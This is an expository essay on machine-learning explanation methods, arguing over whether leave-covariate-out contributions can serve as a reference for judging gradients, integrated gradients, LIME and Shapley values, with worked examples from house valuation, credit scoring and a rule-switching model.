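# Leave-covariate-out contributions as a reference for judging other explanation methods

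## What leaving out an input measures

A machine-learning model turns a list of inputs into a prediction. A lender's model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. Most such models are too large for anyone to see how they produced a given prediction. Researchers have therefore devised methods that give each input a number, called an attribution, meant to express how much that input mattered for a particular prediction.

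The leave-covariate-out contribution is among the simplest explanation methods ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). It measures how much the prediction changes when one input is removed from the model and every other input keeps its observed value. Suppose a model values a house at \$162,737, and at about \$126,270 without the house's quality rating. Then the rating contributed roughly \$36,500 to the valuation. Much of the method's appeal as a reference for judging methods that use calculus or game theory is that it requires neither.

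### Why a yardstick would help

Two explanation methods applied to the same prediction often disagree about which inputs mattered. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which three popular kinds of explanation gave substantially different attributions for the same trained model, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such conflicts to differences in how methods divide credit when the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and in how they treat inputs that tend to vary together.

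When explanation methods disagree, there is no known right answer to check them against. A person can check whether a photograph labelled "cat" contains a cat, but nobody can check in the same way whether income deserved 60 percent of the credit for a loan decision. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls this lack of ground truth a central obstacle, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the whole family of methods, makes the same point. Researchers have proposed scores for the quality of an explanation, but *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) reports that these scores also conflict about which explanation is best. A reference that anyone could compute for any model, and defend on its own terms, would therefore be valuable.

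### Explaining a prediction and explaining accuracy

Write $f(x)$ for the model's prediction on a case with inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and $f_{\setminus j}(x)$ for the prediction without input $j$. The leave-covariate-out contribution of input $j$ is

$$c_j(x) = f(x) - f_{\setminus j}(x).$$

An input's contribution is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The contribution is in the same units as the prediction, and it does not show whether the prediction was right.

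That last property separates it from LOCO importance, an older quantity with a confusingly similar name (LOCO stands for leave-one-covariate-out). LOCO importance measures how much accuracy goes missing along with the input. Let $Y$ be the true outcome and $\ell$ a loss, meaning a penalty for the gap between prediction and outcome. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the modern form:

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f^{(-j)}(X_{-j}), Y\big) - \ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\right].$$

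Here $X_{-j}$ is all inputs except $j$, and $f^{(-j)}$ is a prediction rule that can use only those inputs. Unlike a leave-covariate-out contribution, the formula includes the true outcome and averages over the whole population of cases.

An input can change the prediction a lot while barely changing the error. If the house above had sold for \$144,500, almost midway between its two valuations, the model would have missed by about \$18,200 with or without the quality rating, even though the rating moved the prediction by \$36,500.

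### From refitting to rescoring

The name LOCO comes from Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. They wanted a measure of importance that would still mean something if the working model was wrong, and so they defined it through prediction error. One fits a model on part of the data, deletes input $j$, and fits again with the same procedure. Then, on a fresh case, one computes the excess error

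$$\Delta_j = |Y - f^{(-j)}(X)| - |Y - f(X)|$$

and takes the mean or median over many fresh cases. In one of their simulations, 500 candidate inputs stood beside an outcome that depended on only five of them. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, kept 17 inputs: the five real ones and twelve impostors. The confidence intervals for the median excess error lay well above zero for the five, and hovered around zero for the twelve.

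The idea is older than the name. Gevaert and Saeys credit it to 1997 work by Kohavi and John, and Lei and colleagues note its similarity to the importance measure that Breiman built into random forests (large collections of decision trees) in 2001.

Lei and colleagues also offered a "local" version, which gives an interval for the excess error in each case. Its formula includes the outcome $Y$, so it describes error and is not a leave-covariate-out contribution, although the two are easy to confuse. They tested it on 1,000 simulated cases with six inputs, three of which had no effect. For the three active inputs, the intervals rose above zero at exactly the values where the input's effect was clearly different from zero. For the other three, every interval contained zero. One would hope for the same pattern from an explanation of single predictions.

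Tibshirani (2018), in *LOCO*, a set of slides by one of the method's inventors, is frank about its weak points. The results depend on the fitting procedure, and in a similar simulation the list of inputs reported for a random forest left out two of the five real ones. The slides also consider a version free of any procedure, with the best possible predictions in place of fitted ones:

$$\varphi_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_{-j})\big)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

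The difference inside the square is a leave-covariate-out contribution for an ideal model and an ideal replacement. So under squared error and with perfect models, LOCO importance is proportional to the average squared contribution, which is why the two ideas share a name. This relationship fails for imperfect models, as the house example shows. Even where it holds, LOCO importance doesn't show the sign of a contribution or its size in an individual case, because the contributions are squared and averaged.

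Practitioners made the switch from accuracy to predictions. *Local Feature Importance and Reason Codes using LOCO* (Hall, 2017), a worked example in code, cites Lei and colleagues as its basis. Unlike them, Hall keeps the original model instead of refitting it, and measures the change in the prediction for a single row of data. Hall blanks out one value, scores the row again with the same model, and takes the difference between the two predictions. Hall does not refit because a retrained model can use related inputs to make up for the missing one, which would hide how much the original model relied on it.

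The house valued at \$162,737 comes from this notebook, where a model made of many small decision trees predicts sale prices from 32 inputs. The quality rating raised the valuation by about \$36,500, and the year of the last remodelling lowered it by about \$22,000. Thirteen of the inputs contributed exactly zero. Hall subtracts in the other order, so the signs here are the reverse of those in the notebook.

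In Hall's software, a missing value follows the branch that most of the training data took, at every split in every tree. Those zeros can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the input for this house or that the house's value sends it the same way as the majority. Lot size contributed zero to this house but about \$11,200 to the next one in the table, so the model does use lot size. Pool area contributed zero to every house in the table.

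Hall's motive was partly legal. Credit lenders must give reasons when they turn down an application, and a ranked list of contributions supplies them. *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) describes the same calculation in a commercial product. The software computes it on a random forest that imitates the original model, then rescales the results so that the largest equals 1. The rescaled numbers rank the inputs of one case, but they no longer show the direction of an effect or its size in the prediction's units.

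### Three choices, and three ways to remove an input

"Leaving out an input" can refer to several different calculations. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods all work by withholding inputs from a model, and that three choices define each method: how it removes an input, which model behaviour it observes, and how it summarises the observations as one number per input. LOCO importance refits the model, observes the loss over a dataset, and removes inputs one at a time. The leave-covariate-out contribution also removes inputs one at a time, but it observes a single prediction. Its definition doesn't specify how to remove an input, and most models cannot run with one missing, so whoever uses it has to choose how to remove it.

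Mean replacement puts the input's average $\bar{x}_j$ in place of its observed value:

$$f_{\setminus j}(x) = f(x_{-j}, \bar{x}_j).$$

A reference value replaces the removed input. The average is one example, and zero is a common alternative, as is grey for image pixels.

Averaging out uses the whole range of values the input could take. One computes the prediction for each of them, with the other inputs fixed, and takes the mean:

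$$f_{\setminus j}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-j}, X_j)\big].$$

A variant, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{-j} = x_{-j}]$, averages only over values of input $j$ that are plausible given the other inputs, which matters when inputs are correlated.

Refitting trains a new model that never receives the input:

$$f_{\setminus j}(x) = f^{(-j)}(x_{-j}).$$

Mean replacement and averaging out give the same result whenever the prediction is a straight-line function of the input. Otherwise they can differ, even for an ordinary case. For example, suppose $f(x) = x_1^2$, where $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the case being explained has $x_1 = 0$. Mean replacement changes nothing, so the contribution is 0. Averaging out gives $0 - 1 = -1$, because the average of $x_1^2$ over the data is 1. Both numbers are correct, but mean replacement compares the prediction with the prediction at the average input, while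 averaging out compares it with the average prediction.

Mean replacement and averaging out keep $f$ and feed it altered inputs, so they measure how this model's output would change if it lost the value. Refitting trains a new model without the input, so, as Covert and colleagues observe, the predictions for the reduced set of inputs no longer depend on the original model. It measures what a learning procedure can extract from the data without that input. Mean replacement and averaging out therefore suit someone auditing a lending model already in use. Refitting suits a scientist deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting, because a measurement can have a large contribution under mean replacement even if another one carries the same information. However, refitting takes a training run for every input, while replacing values can create cases that never occur in reality.

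### The methods to compare

The simplest rival is the gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes for a very small change in one input:

$$g_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_j$, is the rate at which the prediction changes with input $j$. It requires no reference value because no input is removed. Gradient times input, $x_j \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_j$, multiplies that rate by the value of the input. For a linear model without a constant term, it splits the prediction exactly into one part per input. For other models, it is a first-order approximation with zero as the implicit reference value.

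Integrated gradients replaces the single rate with an average. One picks a reference case $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to $x$, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

These attributions have the property of additivity: they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the prediction minus the reference prediction.

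The other two methods remove inputs in groups. Let $D$ be the full set of $d$ inputs, and let $u(S)$ be the prediction when only the inputs in a subset $S$ keep their observed values. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many different subsets and fits a simple additive model, $a(S) = b_0 + \sum_{k \in S} b_k$, to the predictions that result. It picks the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

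$$\sum_{S} w(S)\,\big[u(S) - a(S)\big]^2 + R(b).$$

The coefficients $b_j$ are the attributions. The weights $w(S)$ determine which subsets count most. The penalty $R(b)$ often pushes small coefficients to zero, making the explanation sparse, meaning that most inputs get zero.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For every subset of the other inputs, one computes how much the prediction changes when input $j$ joins, and then averages:

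$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S \cup \{j\}) - u(S)\big).$$

SHAP, the best-known software for attributions, estimates this quantity. It too has additivity.

Sarpong and Commey use a very small model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, to show how such methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The prediction to be explained is $f(1, 1) = 1$. They compute integrated gradients for two reference cases and the Shapley value for one, and the same arithmetic extends to the rest. Each pair in the table gives the attribution of the first input and then of the second.

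| Method | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | always uses zero |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights, no penalty | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Leave-covariate-out contribution | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

With the reference (0, 0), removing either input changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-covariate-out contribution of 1. The two contributions sum to 2, although the prediction exceeds the reference prediction by only 1. The leave-covariate-out contribution is therefore not additive, and it can count the same credit twice when inputs work together. With the reference (1, 0), the first input already equals its reference value, so removing it changes nothing and all the credit goes to the second.

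### One term of the Shapley average

The table gives the first input a Shapley value of ½ and a leave-covariate-out contribution of 1. The Shapley value averages two changes in the prediction. If the second input is absent, adding the first leaves the prediction at 0, a change of 0. If the second input is present, adding the first raises the prediction from 0 to 1, a change of 1. The average is ½, and the second change is the leave-covariate-out contribution.

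The same holds for any number of inputs. Set $S = D \setminus \{j\}$ in the Shapley formula, so that every other input is present. The binomial coefficient is then 1, and the term becomes

$$\frac{1}{d}\big(u(D) - u(D \setminus \{j\})\big) = \frac{1}{d}\, c_j(x),$$

provided that both calculations remove inputs in the same way. In Hall's model with 32 inputs, this term would carry 1/32 of the weight. The other 31/32 would go to more than two billion subsets in which at least one further input is missing as well. The weights treat every subset size alike: sets with no other input present get 1/32 between them, sets with one other input get 1/32, and so on up to the full set, which has its 1/32 to itself.

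Covert and colleagues describe removing one input at a time as a weighted average of changes in the prediction, with all the weight on the change from removing that input from the full set. In their comparison, this method shares several of the Shapley value's formal properties. For example, an input that doesn't change the prediction for any subset receives zero. The method lacks additivity, and they object that it neglects complex interactions between inputs. But it takes less computation, because it needs only the original prediction and one more quantity $f_{\setminus j}(x)$ for each input, while an exact Shapley calculation needs a value for each of the $2^d$ subsets.

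People disagree about whether the other subsets provide richer evidence or are a distraction. They describe how the model behaves when several facts about the case are unknown. Dividing the credit fairly requires knowing this behaviour, but someone who wants to know what drove a prediction made with all the facts known may reasonably doubt that it is relevant.

### The proposal

The proposal is to treat the leave-covariate-out contribution as the ground truth that the field lacks, or as a good approximation to it, and to judge gradients, Shapley values and other explanation methods by how closely they match it. This proposal rests on two requirements that any reference must meet.

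The first is that an input the prediction did not use should get exactly zero. By this standard, the thirteen zeros in Hall's table are a merit, because a reader can see from them which parts of the house's description to ignore.

The second is that an attribution should respond to how unusual the input's value is. If a house has a typical garage, the garage is a poor explanation of why its price stands out, however sensitive the model is to garages in general. Higgs and colleagues endorse a version of this idea for gradient times input. They say that when data are rescaled so that every variable has mean zero, a variable near its mean "rightly receives little attribution". Mean replacement applies the same idea to removal, since replacing an input that is already at its mean changes nothing.

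Neither requirement is neutral, and some researchers would reject the search for a single reference. Sarpong and Commey hold that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is valid relative to its own assumptions. Higgs and colleagues build reference explanations from known physical equations, and they construct a separate one for each family of methods because they hold that no single true explanation exists. Anyone who promotes the leave-covariate-out contribution as a common standard has to show why other methods should measure the effect of removing one input with all the others in place.

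## A linear model: why distance from the mean matters

In a linear model, the requirement that an attribution respond to unusual values follows from simple algebra. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k.$$

Replace input $j$ with its mean $\bar{x}_j$ and subtract the new prediction from the old one. Every other term appears in both predictions and cancels, which leaves

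$$c_j(x) = \beta_j x_j - \beta_j \bar{x}_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

An input's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, so an input at its mean contributes nothing, even if its coefficient is large. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes the same product for any reference point, with the model's sensitivity to an input multiplied by the input's distance from that point.

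### Three rankings of the same inputs

Take the model $f = 3a + 0.5b + 2c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ have means of 0, 10 and 4. The case to explain has $a = 0.1$, $b = 18$ and $c = 4$. Its prediction is 17.3, while the prediction with every input at its mean is 13.

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 9 | 8 | 17.3 |
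| Leave-covariate-out contribution | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 4.3 |

Ranking by gradient puts $a$ first. This ranking suits someone who can adjust the inputs and wants to know which one changes the output most per unit. It depends on the units, though. If $a$ is a length in metres, converting it to centimetres cuts its gradient to 0.03 and moves $a$ from first place to last, but its contribution stays at 0.3.

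Gradient times input ranks $b$ first, with $c$ close behind. It divides up the whole prediction of 17.3, implicitly using zero as the reference value. Zero is a sensible reference when it means "none", but much less so when the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If $c$ is a temperature in degrees Celsius, converting it to kelvins raises its attribution from 8 to about 554 without changing any prediction.

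This prediction is 4.3 higher than the prediction at the means, and the leave-covariate-out contributions divide up that difference. Almost all of it comes from $b$, and none comes from $c$, which equals its mean here.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) uses an investment example to distinguish the gradient from gradient times input. An investor's capital in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient shows that another dollar would grow to about ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. Gradient times input shows that \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 comes from the first investment and \$10,000 from the second. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Now suppose that the average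 investor also puts \$100,000 into the first investment but nothing into the second. Under mean replacement, the first contributes zero and the second \$10,000, because this investor ends up richer than average only through the second investment.

In a linear model, the sign of a contribution depends on both the input's coefficient and whether its value is above or below the mean. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 - x_2$ at the point $(1, -1)$, with means of zero. Integrated gradients and mean replacement both give each input a contribution of $+1$. The contribution of $x_2$ is positive because its value is below average and its coefficient is negative. Raising $x_2$ would lower the prediction, so it would be a mistake to read its $+1$ as "more of this raises the prediction."

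### The Shapley value agrees

Sensitivity to deviations separates the leave-covariate-out contribution from the gradient, but it doesn't separate it from the Shapley value. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that for a linear model with independent inputs,

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

which is the contribution derived above. The proof rests on the fact that when input $j$ joins a subset of the others, the prediction changes by the same amount whichever subset it joins. Here, moving $b$ from 10 to 18 adds 4 to the prediction whether $a$ and $c$ are both present, both missing, or present one at a time. The Shapley value averages these four changes, and the average of four 4s is 4.

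Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that the formula requires independent inputs only when the known inputs are used to guess the missing ones. If the missing inputs are filled in without regard to the known ones, the formula holds for any linear model.

Ancona and colleagues prove that in a linear model, with zero as the common reference, removing one input at a time gives the same attributions as gradient times input, integrated gradients and two related methods. They also show that the attributions in every group of inputs sum to the effect of removing the whole group at once only if the model behaves linearly.

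A linear model therefore gives no reason to prefer the leave-covariate-out contribution to the Shapley value. Any argument for preferring it must rest on something else, such as sparsity.

### Where the method of removal starts to matter

Mean replacement and averaging out agree in a linear model but not in a curved one, as the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$ showed. With mean 0 and variance 1, the gap between them is 1 for every case, not only at $x = 0$:

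| Value of x | Mean replacement | Averaging out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |

Under averaging out, an input at its mean gets a contribution of $-1$, and an input one standard deviation away gets none. The $-1$ is sensible, even though it seems to violate the requirement. Suppose $x$ is how far a day's temperature lies above or below a comfortable level, and $x^2$ is the energy a building uses for heating and cooling. A mild day has an average temperature but unusually low energy use. Averaging out attributes the low energy use to the mild weather, whereas mean replacement compares the mild day with another mild day and finds no difference.

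The algebra in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives the general form, using a second-order approximation of the model. For a single input with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the contribution under averaging out is roughly

$$c(x) \approx f'(x)(x - \mu) - \tfrac{1}{2} f''(x)\left[(x - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2\right].$$

At the mean, only $-\tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$ remains, so an average value can get a large contribution if the input varies widely and the model curves sharply at the mean.

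A version of the distance rule also holds for nonlinear models under mean replacement. Ancona and colleagues show, using zero as the reference, that the contribution from removing one input equals its distance from the reference times the model's average slope between the two values. The contribution grows with distance only as long as that average slope doesn't shrink too fast.

The effect of distance from the mean is most lopsided for rare yes/no inputs. Suppose a linear credit score subtracts 100 points for a past bankruptcy, and 1 percent of applicants have one. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.01. The gradient is $-100$ for every applicant, but the contribution is $-100 \times (1 - 0.01) = -99$ points for an applicant with a bankruptcy and $-100 \times (0 - 0.01) = +1$ point for an applicant without one.

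This matches how people explain loan decisions. A lender who refuses a loan will mention the applicant's bankruptcy, but hardly anyone explains an approval by the lack of one. If half of all applicants had a bankruptcy, the contributions would be $-50$ for a bankruptcy and $+50$ for a clean record, and a clean record would be worth mentioning.

The mean, 0.01, is not a value any applicant can have. A linear model still works with it, but in a decision tree that splits at 0.5, it goes down the "no" branch. For a tree with the same 100-point penalty, mean replacement would give contributions of $-100$ for bankrupt applicants and $0$ for the others, while averaging out would still give $-99$ and $+1$.

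### Inputs that are average and still matter

In the first example, $c$ supplies 8 of the 17.3 points in the prediction, and one more unit of it would add 2, but its contribution is zero. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, makes the general objection that fixed reference values can overemphasise inputs that differ from them and hide the importance of inputs close to them. With a black reference image, for instance, the black parts of an object are given no importance.

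Averaging out can help with images. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) compared an all-zero reference with 1,000 randomly drawn ones. With the random references, attributions did appear in sensible dark regions. Averaging out would not help with $c$, because in a linear model both methods of removal give it a contribution of zero.

We also can't recover the coefficient of $c$ from its zero contribution. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, turn a Shapley value back into a coefficient by dividing the value by the input's distance from the mean. This gives the correct coefficient for $b$, $4/8 = 0.5$, but gives $0/0$ for $c$. As with the zeros in Hall's table of house prices, we can't tell from one case whether the model ignores the input.

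Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, start from nearly the opposite intuition. In their example, $x_1$ has a mean of zero, and the model predicts $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. At $x_2 = 2$, these predictions are 8 and $-4$. They expect $x_1$ to matter most near zero, its mean, because a small change there can switch the prediction from one to the other. Averaging out $x_1$ gives it a contribution of $+6$ when it is positive and $-6$ otherwise, regardless of its distance from zero. Mean replacement gives $+12$ and 0. A user could not tell from either set of contributions that a prediction is fragile.

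Defenders of the measure can reply that a contribution explains how a prediction differs from the usual one. The prediction of 17.3 is 4.3 above the usual one, and $c$ cannot account for any of that difference because it has its usual value. This is a good answer only for someone who wants to know what sets a case apart.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that job applicants who receive importance scores may not know what to do to get an interview. It recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe a nearby change that would reverse the decision. In the example, $b$ has the largest contribution but the weakest effect per unit. Raising the prediction by 2 takes four units of $b$ but only one of $c$. Whether $c$ is the better feature to change depends on how hard each is to change, but its contribution of zero gives the applicant no reason to consider it.

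If an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses age, a zero contribution from age for an applicant of average age is no evidence that it doesn't. The auditor has to look at older and younger applicants too, or at the gradient.

### Who decides what is usual

"Usual" is always relative to a population. In a linear model, replacing a population with mean $\mu_j$ by one with mean $\mu'_j$ shifts the contribution of input $j$ by the same amount, $\beta_j(\mu_j - \mu'_j)$, for every case. If the reference population in the first example had an average $b$ of 18, the contribution of $b$ would fall from 4 to 0 and $a$ would rank first with 0.3, but the gradient would not change.

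Sometimes the reader's purpose determines which comparison group to use. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* considers a 67-year-old man with a high predicted risk of death. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex explain the prediction. Doctors are unlikely to make that comparison, so the paper also compares him with other men over 60. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes this as changing the question from what matters for older men relative to everyone to what matters for them relative to other older men.

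Climate research offers a similar choice. Higgs and colleagues recount an experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues explained a network's estimate of global temperature. Against the average of 1850–1880, the explanation highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans as the regions that made 2022 warmer. Against an all-zero input, it showed broad tropical and subtropical patterns, as an account of why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C. Both references are defensible. (A mean state can also be one that a physical system never visits.)

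A lender that refuses a loan can choose which average to compare the applicant with. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance on how lenders must explain refusals, describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum. Other methods that give substantially similar results are also acceptable. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) traces this guidance to 1985. When a score is the sum of the points for each factor, these shortfalls are leave-covariate-out contributions under averaging out, so such contributions were in use decades before anyone proposed them as a reference for judging explanations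 of machine learning models.

The two populations can yield different reasons for refusing the same applicant. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 42, the shortfalls are 15 and 12, so income is the main reason for the refusal. If those who barely passed average 28 and 45, the shortfalls are 8 and 15, so the main reason is payment history.

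*Do not explain without context* (2021) tried three reference populations on a real credit model, for a borrower who had defaulted despite a prediction near the median. Monthly income was the most important input when the borrower was compared with all customers or with those who had paid, who made up most of the data. The breakdown differed more when the borrower was compared with defaulters. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) also found that popular attribution methods are sensitive to the reference on tabular data, and noted that simplistic choices such as all zeros were still common.

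*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) calls the usual choice of population "arbitrary" and recommends choosing one that fits the comparison the user wants to make. For a rejected applicant, it uses counterfactual cases as the reference. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues instead weight the population towards cases similar to the one they are explaining. This can reverse the sign of an attribution, because a prediction may be above the overall average but below the average for similar cases. The comparison can become too narrow, though. As the neighbourhood shrinks around the case, every attribution goes to zero because there is no difference left to explain.

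Anyone who uses leave-covariate-out contributions to judge another method must therefore use the same reference population for both. Otherwise, a Shapley calculation based on all applicants could differ from a leave-covariate-out calculation based on approved applicants, even for a linear model with independent inputs, and the difference would not be evidence against either method.

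## A model that switches between rules: why sparsity matters

In a linear model, averaging out one input at a time gives the same numbers as the Shapley value. The two methods separate once the effect of one input depends on the value of another, and Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model where that dependence is all or nothing. It has six independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and one of them decides which of two rules applies:

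$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0, \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

The input $x_6$ acts as a switch, and the model never uses $x_5$. A lender's model would work similarly if it scored employees on salary and savings, but self-employed applicants on turnover and years of trading. When an employee with a small side business applies, the lender has the turnover on file, but the model doesn't use it. The dispute is whether an explanation of the employee's score should also leave it out.

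### One prediction, worked through

In one case, $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0.1$, $x_3 = 0.9$, $x_4 = -0.5$ and $x_6 = -0.4$. The switch is below zero, so the model adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ and predicts 0.9. The other rule would have given 0.4. The inputs and the prediction all have a mean of zero.

Averaging out $x_1$ gives an average prediction of $0 + 0.1 = 0.1$, so $x_1$ contributes $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Likewise, $x_2$ contributes 0.1. Varying $x_3$ or $x_4$ doesn't change the prediction while $x_6$ stays at −0.4, so both contribute exactly zero. Without $x_6$, each rule is equally likely to apply and the average prediction is $\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0.65$, so the switch contributes 0.25.

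The Shapley value is easiest to compute in an equivalent form: reveal the inputs in random order, record how much the expected prediction moves as each one appears, and average over all orders. For $x_1$, all that matters is whether $x_6$ has already appeared. If it has, the first rule certainly applies and revealing $x_1$ adds 0.8. If it hasn't, the rule has only an even chance of applying and $x_1$ adds 0.4. Each happens in half of the orders, so

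$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0.45) = 0.225.$$

The same steps give 0.075 for $x_2$ and −0.125 for $x_4$. When $x_6$ appears, the expected prediction changes by half the difference between the known terms of the first sum and those of the second. Each of the four terms is known half the time, so $\phi_6 = \tfrac12(0.45 - 0.2) = 0.125$.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ | Sum |
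|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not meaningful |
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Leave-covariate-out, averaging out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.9 |

All four methods give $x_5$ zero. Only the Shapley value gives anything to $x_3$ and $x_4$, and it gives $x_3$ three times as much as $x_2$, although the sum included $x_2$ and not $x_3$. Anyone with access to the model can check the other methods' zeros for $x_3$ by setting $x_3$ to any value and seeing that the prediction stays at 0.9.

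The gradient is also sparse here, so sparsity is no reason to prefer the leave-covariate-out contribution. The gradient's problem, as in the linear model, is that it treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike even though one is eight times as far from its mean as the other. It also assigns zero to the switch.

### Where the credit for x₃ comes from

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) sorts attributions by how much of the interactions between inputs they include. An input's pure effect is the change when it appears before any other input. Its full effect is the change when it appears last, which is the leave-covariate-out contribution. The Shapley value is a partial effect, which lies between the two. In this model, the pure effects of $x_1$ to $x_4$ are 0.4, 0.05, 0.45 and −0.25, and the switch's is 0, so $x_3$ has the largest. The Shapley values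 are exactly halfway between the pure and full effects because every interaction is between the switch and one other input.

More generally, if the other rule applies with probability $p$, then

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{p}{2}\,x_3, \qquad \phi_1 = \left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right)x_1.$$

The credit that leaks to the other rule's inputs is negligible if that rule is rare. The leak is largest for cases that follow a rare rule themselves, and these unusual cases are often the ones people want explained. If the first rule applied to only 1 percent of cases, including ours, $x_3$ would get about 0.446 and $x_1$ about 0.404, so the top-ranked input would be one the model didn't use for this prediction.

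The leak also adds up when there are many rules. Suppose there are ten equally likely rules, each summing two inputs of its own, and all twenty inputs are equally far from their means. Each of the two inputs in use gets 55 percent of its distance from the mean, and each of the other eighteen gets 5 percent. No single unused input looks important, but together they get 45 percent of the credit among the twenty, ignoring signs. The two inputs that produced the prediction still rank highest here, but they might not if the distances were unequal.

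### The switch, and a mean that falls on the boundary

The gradient with respect to $x_6$ is zero because changing $x_6$ very slightly from −0.4 does not flip the switch. Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022) describe this in *RbX* as a general weakness of gradients, because a model can be flat at a given case and still depend on the input a short distance away.

Integrated gradients doesn't solve the problem when the switch is sudden. With a reference case of $x_6 = 0.4$ and every other input at zero, the straight path to our case crosses the boundary halfway, so each rule governs half of it. The first four inputs get attributions of 0.4, 0.05, 0.45 and −0.25, which now ranks $x_3$ first, and the switch gets zero. The attributions add up to 0.65, but the prediction rose by 0.9. The missing 0.25 is the jump at the boundary, which the integral omits because it happens at a single point on the path.

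Mean replacement has a different problem, which is that the mean of $x_6$ is 0, exactly where the model switches rules. As written above, the model applies the first rule at $x_6 = 0$, so replacing −0.4 by 0 doesn't change the prediction and the switch contributes zero. If the model applied the second rule there instead, the prediction would drop to 0.4 and the switch would contribute 0.5. Yet the two versions of the model differ only when $x_6$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. In practice the mean would be estimated from a sample, and the contribution would be 0.5 if the estimate were 0.003 but 0 if it were −0.003.

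The Shapley value is more exposed to this accident. If it uses the same all-zero reference case, the convention changes every attribution:

| Rule that applies at x₆ = 0 | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leave-covariate-out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Leave-covariate-out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
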